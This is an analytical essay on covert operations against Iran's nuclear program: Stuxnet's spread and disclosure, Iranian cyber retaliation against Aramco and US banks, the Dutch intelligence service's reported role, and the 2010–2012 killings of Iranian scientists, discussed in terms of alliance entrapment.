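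Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it passed through. Symantec used 3,280 samples of the worm to trace 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, which occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organizations with a presence in Iran. The worm then spread over local networks and on memory sticks to about 1,800 computer domains. Symantec concluded that it had spread beyond the original organizations because they worked with partners.

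Natanz had no Internet connection, so Stuxnet had to spread through other machines nearby to reach the control computers there. Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted collateral spread, meaning effects on systems or people that an operation was not aimed at, as necessary for reaching their target.

The worm interfered with machinery only after a series of checks. It first looked for the Siemens programming software and then for a particular model of controller with a particular communications card. At least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of motors, had to be connected to that card, and they had to be made by either Fararo Paya in Tehran or Vacon in Finland. The converters also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that includes the normal speed of the centrifuges at Natanz. A waterworks with Siemens controllers would have passed the first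 check or two but failed the rest, so the worm would not have damaged its machinery. Even when a site passed every check, the worm recorded the converters' behavior for almost 13 days before interfering with them.

Stuxnet's developers put some limits on its spread. A copy on a memory stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop infecting new machines after June 24, 2012.

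An infected machine with an Internet connection sent servers in Malaysia and Denmark its name, its network details and whether it had the Siemens software, and the attackers could send back new code for it to run. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have made other uses of computers belonging to tens of thousands of people and companies with no part in Iran's nuclear program.

Outsiders also had to clean up the infection. Microsoft issued patches in August, September and October 2010, and Symantec worked with emergency response teams to warn the victims. If cleaning a machine cost $100, which is only a guess, the owners of the roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran would have paid $4 million in total, which is little compared with the cost of almost any military operation. But the owner of an infected computer in Indonesia had nobody to seek compensation from, while a country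 hit by a stray bomb can at least demand it from the government that dropped the bomb.

### The quarrel over the code

Within days of the escape, according to Sanger's sources, CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell and General James Cartwright told President Obama and Vice President Joe Biden about it at a tense meeting in the White House Situation Room. They said that a mistake in the code had allowed the worm onto a computer that an engineer had attached to the centrifuges. The engineer later took this computer out of the plant and went online with it. The worm did not detect that it was somewhere new, and it began copying itself around the world.

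One briefer blamed a modification by the Israelis and added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity." Biden was furious and reportedly said, "It's got to be the Israelis. They went too far."

This account relies on officials who spoke to Sanger anonymously. Some of them had been in the room and had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for the error. Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had introduced it.

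Symantec's data also fit poorly with the story that the worm escaped through one engineer's computer. Symantec traced the infections in its data to ten sources at five organizations, beginning in the summer of 2009. If the story were right, most of the infections should trace back to a single source at Natanz in the summer of 2010. The worm had also copied itself from the start, so the copying was not a malfunction.

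The worm did become better at spreading. The June 2009 version had fewer ways of copying itself, while the March 2010 version was the first to use the shortcut flaw and accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec traced. The "error" may therefore have been a decision to make the worm more infectious, perhaps because the earlier version was not reaching the right machines. Such a decision would fit Biden's complaint better than a programming mistake would, but it would not show which partner was responsible. Symantec had few samples from 2009, so the early version may have spread more widely than the figures indicate.

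The briefer's admission is more revealing than Biden's guess because, if accurate, it means the people running the operation could not tell the president whether his own side had approved the code that was then spreading. Washington had brought Israel into every part of the sabotage to restrain Israel, and as a result the United States shared responsibility for changes that American officials may never have seen.

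Obama asked whether to shut the operation down. His advisers told him they did not know how much the Iranians understood and that the worm was still causing havoc, and he let it continue. Sanger reports that two newer versions hit Natanz in the following weeks. But by February 2011 Symantec had found only three versions, and the attackers had compiled the last one in April 2010, before the escape. Either the later versions stayed inside the plant, as the officials said the earlier ones were supposed to, or the officials got the order of events wrong.

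### The operation becomes public

For almost two years, the sponsors of Stuxnet were widely suspected but had not been officially identified. Sanger's article of June 1, 2012, adapted from his book *Confront and Conceal* and based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, largely ended the uncertainty. Obama had repeatedly told aides he feared that even a limited American acknowledgment could let other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. He never acknowledged the operation, but the article reported its code name, the White House meetings about it and the questions he had asked.

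Later that month, Nakashima, Miller and Tate reported in *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts* (Washington Post) that the United States and Israel had also built Flame, a spying program that posed as a Microsoft update and could switch on a computer's microphone, log keystrokes and copy the screen. Their sources said Flame was part of Olympic Games, the operation that produced Stuxnet. Sanger's sources had told him it was not, so at least some of the officials talking to reporters were misinformed or were misleading them.

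The FBI began investigating the leaks. Financial Cryptography (2012), a blog, treated the investigation as confirmation that the reports were basically accurate. An investigation suggests that someone disclosed real secrets, but it does not confirm every detail that reporters published. It was also awkward for the administration, because it is hard to prosecute someone for revealing an operation without admitting that the operation took place. Cartwright pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him in January 2017.

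Iran's leaders can't have learned much from the newspaper reports about who their enemies were, because they had already blamed the West for the worm in 2010. But the reports made it harder for them to present the matter as an unsolved technical problem, which in theory could have increased the pressure on them to respond.

### Aramco, RasGas and the banks

In August 2012 a virus called Shamoon infected the computers of Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Panetta, by then secretary of defense, described the attack to business executives in New York that October in a speech titled *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012). Shamoon replaced crucial system files with a picture of a burning American flag and overwrote the data on each machine. More than 30,000 computers became useless and had to be replaced. Days later a similar attack hit RasGas, a Qatari natural gas producer.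 Panetta called Shamoon probably the most destructive attack on private business up to that time.

He did not say who was responsible. He mentioned Iran only later in the speech, as a country making a concerted effort to use cyberspace to its advantage. Other American officials, speaking anonymously, blamed Iranian hackers for both attacks, according to MPR News' *Iran hackers behind Gulf oil cyberattacks, U.S. says* (2012).

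A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice had claimed responsibility for the attack on Aramco. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky Lab thought independent activists were more likely culprits than the Iranian state, because the code was unsophisticated and contained mistakes. *NSA Acknowledges What We All Feared* (We Need More Science, 2015) repeats their reasoning. But governments also employ mediocre programmers, and Iran's cyber unit was new in 2012.

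Better evidence of Iranian responsibility emerged in February 2015, when The Intercept published a top secret National Security Agency memo, taken by Edward Snowden, in *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015). In the memo, *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ* (April 12, 2013), NSA staff attributed the destruction at Aramco to Iran without qualification. They were preparing their director for dealings with GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and had no need to persuade the public. However, they did not give their evidence or mention RasGas.

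The best-documented attacks are those on American banks. In 2016 prosecutors in New York charged seven Iranians with flooding the websites of 46 companies, most of them financial, on more than 176 days between late 2011 and mid-2013. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians For Conducting Coordinated Campaign*, the men took control of thousands of other people's computers and used them to send traffic to a bank all at once, at up to 140 gigabits per second. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online. The attackers took no customer data, but the banks spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks.

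Prosecutors said the Revolutionary Guards sponsored the two Iranian companies that employed the seven men. One allegedly received credit toward his compulsory military service for his hacking. The indictment contains only allegations, but it is unusually specific about dates, companies and each man's job.

If Iran was retaliating for Stuxnet, much of the retaliation hit Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which had no known part in the worm. Both were security partners of the United States, and their energy companies would have suffered for American and Israeli decisions on which, as far as anyone knows, neither country was consulted. That would be a mild form of entrapment, since it drew them into a conflict they had not chosen, although neither had to fight. The American banks that were attacked had no say in Stuxnet either, but their government took part in it.

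### What was Iran retaliating for?

It is easy to tell this as a story in which Stuxnet came first and Iran hit back. The dates make it less simple.

| Date | Pressure on Iran | Attacks attributed to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| June–November 2010 | Researchers expose Stuxnet, and Iran admits that malware reached its nuclear sites | |
| December 2011–March 2012 | The United States and Europe impose heavy sanctions on Iran's banks and oil | Occasional flooding of US bank websites begins |
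| April 2012 | A cyberattack disrupts Iran's oil industry | |
| June 2012 | Press reports describe the American and Israeli roles in Stuxnet and Flame | |
| August 2012 | | Shamoon hits Aramco, and a similar attack hits RasGas |
| September 2012 | | The flooding of bank websites becomes almost weekly |
| May 2013 | | The flooding ends |

The attack on Saudi Aramco came two years after Stuxnet was discovered. Iran may have needed that time to build up its forces, but the attack looks more like retaliation for a cyberattack four months earlier, in April 2012. That attack used a wiper, malware that destroys data, against Iran's oil industry, and The Hill reports that Iran had to disconnect some of its oil companies from the Internet. The Aramco attack used the same kind of malware against the same industry, whereas Stuxnet was a worm in a uranium plant.

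NSA staff wrote in their memo that the two oil attacks were similar and that Iran "has demonstrated a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." They gave no motive for the attack on Aramco, but wrote that intercepted communications indicated the bank attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector." They added that senior Iranian officials knew about the bank attacks.

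That is probably the best evidence that sabotage of the nuclear program led to retaliation, but the wording is broad enough to cover Stuxnet, the killing of scientists and perhaps sanctions. The memo dates the start of the bank attacks to August 2012, whereas the prosecutors, who had three more years to investigate, put it at about December 2011. If the prosecutors are right, the campaign began before the wiper and the press reports, around the time Washington was moving against Iran's central bank. Flooding banks would have been a natural response to sanctions on banks. The later move to almost weekly attacks could still have been a response to the events of April and June.

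The memo partly supports The Intercept's claim that Western cyberattacks taught Iran to make its own, but little of that support concerns Stuxnet. The memo compares the Aramco attack only with the attack on Iran's oil industry. Shamoon erased ordinary office computers, whereas Stuxnet secretly changed the speed of centrifuges. Panetta himself said that flooding websites was not new. Stuxnet may have given Iran a reason to retaliate and encouraged it to build a cyber force, but the model for the Aramco attack was probably the wiper used against Iran's oil industry.

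The April attack matters to the alliance question because it was apparently not a joint operation. Officials told Nakashima and colleagues that Israel had directed it alone, catching the Americans off guard. Iran Times' *April cyber attack on Iran not approved by US*, which summarizes the Post's reporting, adds that some American intelligence officials were dismayed. Iran called in outside experts to investigate the attack, and they discovered Flame, so the United States lost the secrecy of a spying tool that had gone undetected for at least five years.

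If the unnamed officials are right, Israel extended the sabotage to Iran's oil industry without asking Washington, exposed a joint intelligence program and may have provoked the attacks on two Gulf companies. The defense secretary who then had to warn American business about those attacks had earlier told the president that Stuxnet was loose, and had spent the early months of 2012 expecting an Israeli air strike. Wiping oil company computers did not delay enrichment, though it was arguably better than bombing Natanz and perhaps helped the Israeli government feel that it was doing something. The attack suggests that joint sabotage had not given Washington control even over Israel's other sabotage.

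The NSA seems to have kept some distance from its partner. According to the memo, GCHQ had long wanted the two agencies to work on Iran in a three-way arrangement with Israel's signals intelligence service. The NSA opposed a general arrangement and in January 2013 agreed only to a trial on a single topic. The memo does not explain the NSA's reluctance, which predated the trial and may have had nothing to do with the April attack.

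### Escalation without war

After Stuxnet was exposed, the attacks on both sides became broader and more visible. Stuxnet had damaged a few buildings' worth of machines at one plant. By autumn 2012, the targets included the Iranian and Saudi oil industries, Qatar's gas industry and dozens of American companies. Iran was also accused of attacking Israeli diplomats. Yet Iran did not go to war with Israel or the United States, then or for years afterwards.

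Part of the reason is that the attacks were not severe enough to make a government feel obliged to use force. In his speech Panetta said the United States needed the option to act if it detected an imminent attack that would cause "significant, physical destruction in the United States" or kill American citizens. The attack on Aramco took place abroad and destroyed data, and the attacks on the banks cost money and caused a lot of inconvenience. Panetta also promised to defend allies, but he did not say how serious an attack on an ally would have to be for the United States to act.

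Carson's theory that rivals keep each other's secrets to avoid escalation fits some of this. A previously unknown group claimed the attack on Aramco, and Panetta declined to name Iran in public even while other officials were doing so in private. That left Obama free to respond or not. If secrecy helped keep the peace after the disclosures about Stuxnet, it was mostly Iran's secrecy. The American and Israeli part in Stuxnet was widely known by August 2012, but Iran's leaders still chose a form of retaliation that they could disown.

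But there are simpler explanations for why neither side went to war. Iran was much weaker than the United States, its economy was under severe strain, and it had good reason to think that Israel was looking for a pretext to bomb it. Obama wanted time for sanctions to work. Both governments might have avoided a war over damaged computers even if each had openly claimed its attacks. The case shows that exposure need not lead to war, but not how much deniability helped to prevent one.

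In April 2013 the NSA's staff saw no sign that Iran was planning a destructive attack on an American or British target, but they would not rule one out, especially if international pressure on Iran increased. They also expected the attacks on banks to continue. Those attacks ended in May, about two months after American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman, and diplomacy may have contributed.

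Prosecutors say that Hamid Firoozi, one of the seven men charged over the bank attacks, repeatedly got into the control system of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, between August 28 and September 18, 2013. He could read the water level and temperature. Normally he could also have opened and closed the sluice gate, but it was disconnected for maintenance. Prosecutors do not allege that he tried to move it. If the gate had been connected and he had moved it, flooding people's homes, Obama might have had to decide whether this was the kind of attack Panetta had described.

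## The Netherlands' reported part in Stuxnet without its government's knowledge

Unlike Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the Netherlands reportedly had a part in Stuxnet. According to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, the country's intelligence service helped get the worm into Natanz without the Dutch cabinet's knowledge. That help could have given Iran a reason to retaliate. The newspaper first reported the Dutch role in 2019 and published a fuller and rather different account in January 2024.

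### Two engineers

In 2004 the CIA and the Mossad asked the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, for help, as Zetter and Modderkolk reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019), the English version of the first account. The AIVD was a good choice because it had long watched the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and had broken into an Iranian defense email system in 2000, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*.

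The AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees and a believable history of contracts. The Iranians distrusted the first, and it never got into Natanz. The second company installed equipment, which gave an Iranian engineer working for the AIVD a way to enter the plant several times. The Americans and Israelis used the details he collected about the control systems to adapt the worm, and he reportedly carried it in on a memory stick in about September 2007. Four intelligence sources, Dutch and foreign, confirmed the AIVD's contribution, and one called the Dutch route the most important way of getting the worm into the plant.

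In 2024 the newspaper named a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked for a heavy transport company in Dubai. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* reports that the AIVD recruited him in 2005, when he was already doing business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. Aksunger (2024), in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*, reports that he installed infected equipment at Natanz in 2007. The newspaper's reporter, Huib Modderkolk, spent two years investigating and interviewed dozens of people, 19 of them from the AIVD and its military counterpart.

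The number of interviews is impressive, but it does not show how many of those people knew any particular detail. In 2019, four intelligence sources vouched for the Dutch role, yet the newspaper later changed its account of who carried the worm. Both men may have worked for the AIVD and brought something in. The claim that the service helped to reach Natanz is much better supported than any account of how the worm got there.

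### The pump and the dates

One of Modderkolk's sources said that Van Sabben installed a water pump with the worm on it, and that the worm could spread once somebody connected the pump to the plant's systems. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* quoted an objection from Ralph Langner, the control-systems expert who had linked the worm to Iran in 2010: "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet." A pump on its own has nowhere to store a Windows program, but an electronic controller supplied with it, or the laptop of the technician who set it up, might have carried the worm. The source may therefore have simplified a story that was basically true, or may have passed on something false.

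Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, talked to the newspaper but would not confirm the pump story because the subject was still secret. He had reportedly told one of the newspaper's sources that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. The security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted that figure.

The dates conflict as well. Most summaries put the sabotage in 2007 and Van Sabben's death, in a motorcycle accident in Dubai, about two years later. SecurityWeek says he died two weeks after the attack. Since he died in January 2009, SecurityWeek's account would put the attack at the end of 2008 or in the first days of 2009. The two weeks might instead run from another event, such as a last trip to Iran.

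The earlier date fits the technical evidence reasonably well. Langner (2013), in *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*, described a subtler version of the worm that interfered with valves and had infected Iranian control systems as early as 2007. Van Sabben died before June 2009, when the infections that Symantec traced began. If he delivered anything, it was probably the valve version rather than the later code that spread around the world.

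An older report suggests that at least part of the story was not invented later. In September 2008, almost two years before outsiders discovered Stuxnet, Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) quoted another Dutch newspaper, De Telegraaf, on an ultra-secret AIVD operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry. The service had recently recalled one of its agents because it expected an American attack on Iran. This may have been a different agent or even a different operation, but the newspaper report gave Dutch ministers a reason in 2008 to ask the AIVD what it was doing in Iran.

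### Who knew what

Van Sabben himself probably did not know the details, according to Computable, a Dutch technology news site. His family told the newspaper that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack. He may have realized what he had delivered, or just have been afraid of arrest.

De Volkskrant reported that the AIVD knew it was taking part in an operation to sabotage Iran's nuclear program but did not know that its agent would bring in a computer virus. Joost Sneller, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked the government about both claims in written questions. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published the questions and answers in *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024).

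The evidence that the cabinet did not know is weaker than the headlines suggested. DutchNews.nl reports only that neither Jan Peter Balkenende's cabinet nor the parliamentary committee on the secret services heard that a Dutch national had spread the virus. A minister could have known that the AIVD was helping with sabotage without knowing that detail. Computable reports that the newspaper left it unclear whether Balkenende knew of the operation, and that he declined to comment.

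Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law at Leiden, treats the stronger version as true. In Universiteit Leiden's *Government unaware of Dutch involvement in Iran nuclear weapons programme sabotage*, he objects that a spy went on a mission no one knew about, which "could have put us in direct conflict with Iran." He thinks the government should control the crucial parts of such an operation.

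Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher in cybersecurity at Rotterdam, thinks the criticism damages trust in the services for no good reason. He argues in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* that the AIVD did not act on its own. If it was not fully aware of the operation, it could not reasonably have informed ministers. If its leaders were aware, they very probably did speak to the ministers responsible, because the official explanation of the law calls it "evident" that a minister takes part in such risky decisions.

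The second branch is an inference about what people did, based on what the rules required. It may well be right, since senior officials have strong reasons to get a minister's approval for something that could end their careers. But intelligence services sometimes break such rules, and a rule that depends on officials recognizing a risky case doesn't help when they miss one.

A bigger problem with the first branch is that it treats incomplete knowledge as no knowledge. According to the newspaper, the AIVD knew the purpose of the operation and was unaware only of the method, and the purpose was what a minister most needed to hear. Iran could have held the Netherlands responsible for sabotage at its most important nuclear site whether the agent carried a virus or a bomb. Wim Kuijken, a former top civil servant whom Sneller cites, said that informing the minister was part of the AIVD's professional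 duty, and that the prime minister should know too because of the possible geopolitical implications.

Even if Scherpenisse is right that the AIVD was uninformed, this only partly answers Voermans. The service would not have hidden the operation from ministers, but nobody in the Netherlands would have been able to judge the danger.

### What parliament learned

The government has never confirmed or denied any of this. In October 2019 Stef Blok, the foreign minister, answered questions from Sadet Karabulut of the Socialist Party, reproduced in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Karabulut (SP)* (2019). Blok said the reports were the journalist's responsibility, but disclosed that the AIVD had checked Modderkolk's book before publication for state secrets and anything that might endanger people. That shows the service took the book seriously, though it would presumably have checked a partly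 wrong book too.

Two months later Karabulut proposed an independent inquiry into whether the attack on Iran had been legal. She said she wanted a ruling on Stuxnet itself, regardless of any Dutch involvement. In the debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale rechtsorde in het digitale domein*, Blok advised the house against her motion and said questions about the intelligence services belonged in the committee on the secret services.

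The 2024 article prompted three more sets of questions, and Hugo de Jonge, the interior minister, answered all of them on January 26. Two members of the party New Social Contract asked whether ministers had approved the operation in advance, and whether Dutch services had become so dependent on foreign partners that those partners could withhold crucial details from them. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024) records De Jonge's reply that the services had worked under ministerial responsibility then and still did, that international cooperation was essential, and that he could not discuss how it worked. He did say that the law in force in 2007 had allowed the services to carry out "disruption" operations. The current law does not use the word "sabotage".

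Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party also asked him whether the Netherlands had committed an act of war and whether anyone had investigated Van Sabben's death. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024) contains no substantive answer to either question.

De Jonge referred the members to the committee on the secret services (CIVD), which consists of party leaders and meets behind closed doors. By then the committee had finished with the matter. According to its *Annual report 2024* (2025), it asked for a letter at the start of January, held an extra meeting with the interior and defense ministers on January 18, and then saw no reason to ask anything further. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ministers showed that their predecessors had approved the operation or that the newspaper had got it wrong, or whether the party leaders simply decided that a mission from 2007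 was not worth more of their time.

In April 2024 the committee also agreed that its current and former members may not reveal what it had *not* been told. The annual report does not connect this rule to Iran, but the rule would bar a member from telling a reporter that the committee had never heard of the operation. The public is therefore unlikely to learn from the committee whether a service bypassed it.

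A separate review body for the services can investigate on its own initiative. De Jonge told Sneller he did not know whether it planned to, and no public inquiry seems to have followed.

### Committed without being asked

Snyder's account of entrapment assumes that a government roughly knows what its ally is doing and can decide how far to support it. Robert Gates could advise against giving Israel bombs in 2008 because Israel had to ask for them. If de Volkskrant is right, Dutch ministers never received a request. The Americans and Israelis needed somebody who could get into Natanz, and an intelligence service could provide that person without a cabinet vote.

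To protect the operation, the partners followed ordinary secrecy practice and told the AIVD only what it needed to know, and the AIVD apparently did the same with its own government. Each decision was defensible, since every extra person who knows about a spy makes it more likely that he will be caught. But together they meant that the service consented on behalf of a country whose leaders did not know what they were risking. This is a form of entrapment. Governments usually resist entrapment by threatening to withhold support, but the Dutch government could not do so because it did not know it was giving any.

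The ministers also lost some bargaining power. If the Dutch route was the most important one, their refusal might have delayed the operation by months. They could have asked what the equipment would do, or what help the Netherlands would get if Iran found out.

The worst danger was probably that Iran would capture the agent. The worm's code held only ambiguous clues to its makers, but if Iran had arrested a Dutch citizen at Natanz, it could have identified him and blamed his country. It would hardly have believed that his government knew nothing about him. If Iran had then retaliated with force, the Netherlands could have turned to its NATO allies, most of which would not have known about the operation.

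None of this happened. Iran's foreign ministry responded to the 2019 report only by questioning the Dutch orally. The Dutch gave the same answer they had given parliament, that the reports were the journalist's responsibility. This mild reaction suggests that Voermans's fear was somewhat exaggerated, although Iran was responding to a newspaper article twelve years after the event and might have behaved differently if it had held a prisoner in 2007.

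Other European countries may have run a similar risk. NL Times reports that Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens systems that ran the centrifuges, and that Britain and France made contributions that are still unknown. Computable, summarizing the same 2019 article, also lists Germany and France and calls the French role unclear. These claims are far less detailed than the Dutch one. Supplying technical details also exposes a country less than sending an agent, and whoever supplied them could have believed they were for spying. If the claims are right, six countries had some part in Stuxnet, and it is unclear whether German, British and French ministers knew any more about it than Dutch ministers did.

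## Killings of Iranian scientists and blame on the wrong partner, 2007–2012

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists linked to Iran's nuclear program. Iran blamed both the United States and Israel. The United States denied any part in the killings but still risked Iranian retaliation for them. If the Dutch reports are right, the Netherlands ran a similar risk over an operation that its intelligence service had helped with.

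The first scientist killed may have been Ardeshir Hosseinpour, an expert on electromagnetism who died in 2007. Accounts conflict over whether he breathed in gas at home or died in an explosion at his laboratory in Isfahan. The later cases are clearer. *Nonproliferation and Covert War*, a talk given in late 2011 by Ford, a former American official, lists the first three of them. In January 2010 a motorcycle bomb killed a senior physicist at Tehran University. That November, motorcyclists attached small bombs to the cars of two scientists driving to work. Majid Shahriari died, while Fereydoon Abbasi survived and later ran Iran's atomic energy organization. In July 2011 a passing motorcyclist shot a third scientist dead. Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan was killed in January 2012, and no comparable killing followed until that of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020.

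Ford noticed that Iran openly accused the United States and Israel of the killings, but denied reports of explosions at its facilities or called them accidents. Calling a fire an accident eases the pressure to retaliate, and this is plausible when the plant is closed to outsiders. Iran could hardly say the same of a killing when the bomb went off in morning traffic and the victim had a public funeral.

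Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how long the killings delayed Iran's nuclear program. The journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman write in their 2012 history of Israeli intelligence that some frightened scientists left the program, and that specialists from China, Russia and Pakistan became reluctant to join it despite generous pay. Sanger thought it was impossible to know from outside whether the pressure was working or making Iran more determined. The fear probably mattered more than the loss of four people's expertise, but its effect is much harder to measure than a loss of centrifuges.

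### Who was behind the killings

Most writers on the subject hold the Mossad responsible for the killings. Raviv and Melman call the motorcycle practically a trademark of its assassination unit. Writers agree less about who rode the motorcycles.

In February 2012, NBC News reported, citing American officials, that the scientists' killers belonged to the People's Mujahedin of Iran (MEK), a dissident group, and that Israel's secret service financed, trained and armed the group. Opinio Juris' *NBC* (2012), a law blog post, reproduces part of the report. According to The Hill's *Israel teams with Iranian terror group in assassinations*, the officials said the Obama administration knew about the campaign but had no part in it. The MEK had already called claims of its involvement "absolutely false," and Israel's foreign ministry declined to comment.

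Raviv and Melman reject the idea that Israel hired outsiders. They say the Mossad would not have shown its best methods to people it did not trust, and that it used Israelis, including Jews who had left Iran after the 1979 revolution. Both versions rely on anonymous sources. NBC's sources had an interest in distancing Washington from the killings, while anyone speaking for the Mossad would have wanted it to get the credit.

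An Iranian investigator who traced a killing to the MEK might well have suspected Washington too. The United States listed the MEK as a terrorist organization, but Opinio Juris notes that the group had many supporters among American Democrats and Republicans.

Sanger maintains that the Obama administration did not knowingly help Israel find the scientists and kept to the 1976 American ban on assassination. He also concedes that American officials took care not to ask many questions. They were sharing intelligence about Iran's nuclear program with Israel, and some of it could have helped Israel choose targets. American officials seem to have known enough to ask questions and preferred not to, whereas the Dutch cabinet apparently lacked the information to ask what its service was doing in Iran.

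### January 2012

On January 11, 2012, two men on a motorcycle stuck a magnetic bomb to the car of Roshan, a 32-year-old deputy director of the Natanz enrichment plant. The explosion killed him and his driver and wounded a passer-by, according to VOA's *US Denies Role in Iranian Nuclear Scientist's Death* (2012). Iran blamed Israel and the United States, as it had after earlier attacks, and by January 14 it claimed to have information tying the Americans to the killing. Haaretz's *Western intelligence sources tell Time Magazine Israel's Mossad targeted Iranian scientist* (2012) reported that claim and also cited Western intelligence sources who blamed the Mossad.

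VOA reports that the State Department at first declined to respond to the accusation. Later that day the White House said the United States had "absolutely nothing to do" with the killing and condemned it. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton denied "any United States involvement in any kind of act of violence inside Iran." Her spokeswoman expressed sympathy to the dead man's family, according to Morocco World News (2012).

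Clinton's denial was unusually firm, coming from an official whose government had its own covert operations in Iran. Such governments often refuse to comment on any operation, so that refusing to comment on one doesn't suggest they were behind it. Once a government has denied one operation, people may take its silence about the next as an admission. The denial was also very broad. The United States had reportedly spent years breaking centrifuges at the plant where Roshan worked. Clinton may not have counted that as violence, but Iranian officials who suspected an American role in Stuxnet had little reason to believe a blanket denial.

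Nuclear diplomacy may explain why the United States denied involvement so firmly. MERIP (2012), a publication on Middle Eastern politics, reports that back-channel efforts to restart talks with Iran were under way. The day before the killing, the administration had pressed the Washington Post to correct an article that described a senior intelligence official as eager for sanctions to bring down the regime. Iran's government would have little to gain from a deal if it believed its opponents wanted to overthrow it, and an American murder of a scientist would have supported that belief. Immediately after her denial, which ABC News' *U.S. Denies Role in Iranian Nuclear Scientist's Assassination* (2012) quotes at length, Clinton spoke of the need for an understanding between Iran, its neighbors and the rest of the world.

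Within days of the killing, the United States and Israel announced that they had postponed Austere Challenge 12, an air-defense drill that was to be their largest joint exercise. Foreign Policy In Focus' *In Signal to Israel and Iran, Obama Delays War Exercise* treats the delay as a message from Obama. But most of the evidence suggests that Washington was not withholding a public show of support from Israel in response to the killing.

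Sources in both countries told Reuters (2012) that the US-Israeli exercise was not postponed to avoid further tension with Iran, while Israeli media had blamed the budget. Foreign Policy In Focus itself relays a report that Defense Minister Barak had asked for the delay in December, before Roshan died. According to FAS's *US-Israel Military Exercises Spawn Mixed Messages*, the Pentagon was still saying in September that Israel had requested it. Washington might have wanted to warn Israel privately and let it save face in public. But if Barak did ask in December, the postponement was not a response to the killing.

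One American official gave a more worrying explanation, that Barak wanted to keep open the option of striking Iran in the spring. Foreign Policy In Focus doubted this, reasoning that Israel would have wanted practice tracking and intercepting missiles before starting a war. Still, American military officials shared the worry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Israel postpone military exercise amid tension with Iran* (2012). By then four scientists were dead and Israel seemed closer to an air strike than before, so it is hard to argue that the killings had been a substitute for one.

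### Mossad officers posing as Americans

Two days after Roshan's death, Mark Perry wrote in *Foreign Policy* that Mossad officers had posed as CIA officers in 2007 and 2008 to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group based in Pakistan (Perry, 2012). This would have been a false flag, an operation staged so that someone else appears responsible. The Mossad officers carried American passports and dollars, Perry wrote, and some of the meetings took place in London. Jundallah had killed Iranian officials as well as women and children.

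Press reports had accused the CIA of secretly supporting Jundallah on White House orders. According to Perry's sources, American intelligence investigated and concluded in a series of memos that the United States had barred even incidental contact with the group, and that the Israelis had been using the CIA's name. President Bush "went absolutely ballistic" when he heard, one serving officer said. The White House worried that Israel was exposing Americans to retaliation in kind. Iran was also pressing Pakistan to crack down on Jundallah, so an apparent American link to the group strained Washington's relations with Pakistan.

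Perry's sources were two serving intelligence officers, one of whom had read the memos, and four retired officers who confirmed that the operation had existed. All six were anonymous. He wrote that no evidence linked Jundallah to the recent killings of scientists. His report of a false-flag operation therefore does not show that Roshan's killers posed as Americans.

Israel normally says nothing about reports on the Mossad, but this time a senior official called the story "absolute nonsense." The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report* explains that officials feared a return of the ill feeling between the two countries' intelligence services that followed the case of Jonathan Pollard, an American who spied for Israel in the 1980s. The official also argued that if the story were true, Meir Dagan, the former head of the Mossad, could not have set foot in Washington. This argument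 is weak because it assumes the United States would have punished him. In Perry's account, Bush was furious, but Israel's relationship with Jundallah continued to trouble his administration until it left office.

Perry told +972 Magazine in an interview, *Israel, if you want to be welcome in U.S*, that he had worked on the article for 18 months and that its timing was a coincidence. He said he had offered to withdraw it if American officials gave him reason to doubt it, and had heard nothing back. Their silence is weak evidence in his favor, because the story gave Iran a reason to stop blaming Americans for Jundallah's attacks.

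Later reporting complicates his account. Risen and Apuzzo (2014), in *Getting Close to Terror, but Not to Stop It*, found that before a Jundallah car bomb killed 11 Revolutionary Guards in 2007, an American intelligence report had warned that something big was about to happen in Iran. The warning came through Thomas McHale, a Port Authority of New York and New Jersey detective in touch with an informant inside the group. The FBI had been paying the informant since 1996, according to The Daily Beast's *US Kept Unauthorized Terrorist Ties*, and the CIA had not authorized all of McHale's contacts with him. American officials denied ever knowing enough to stop the attacks.

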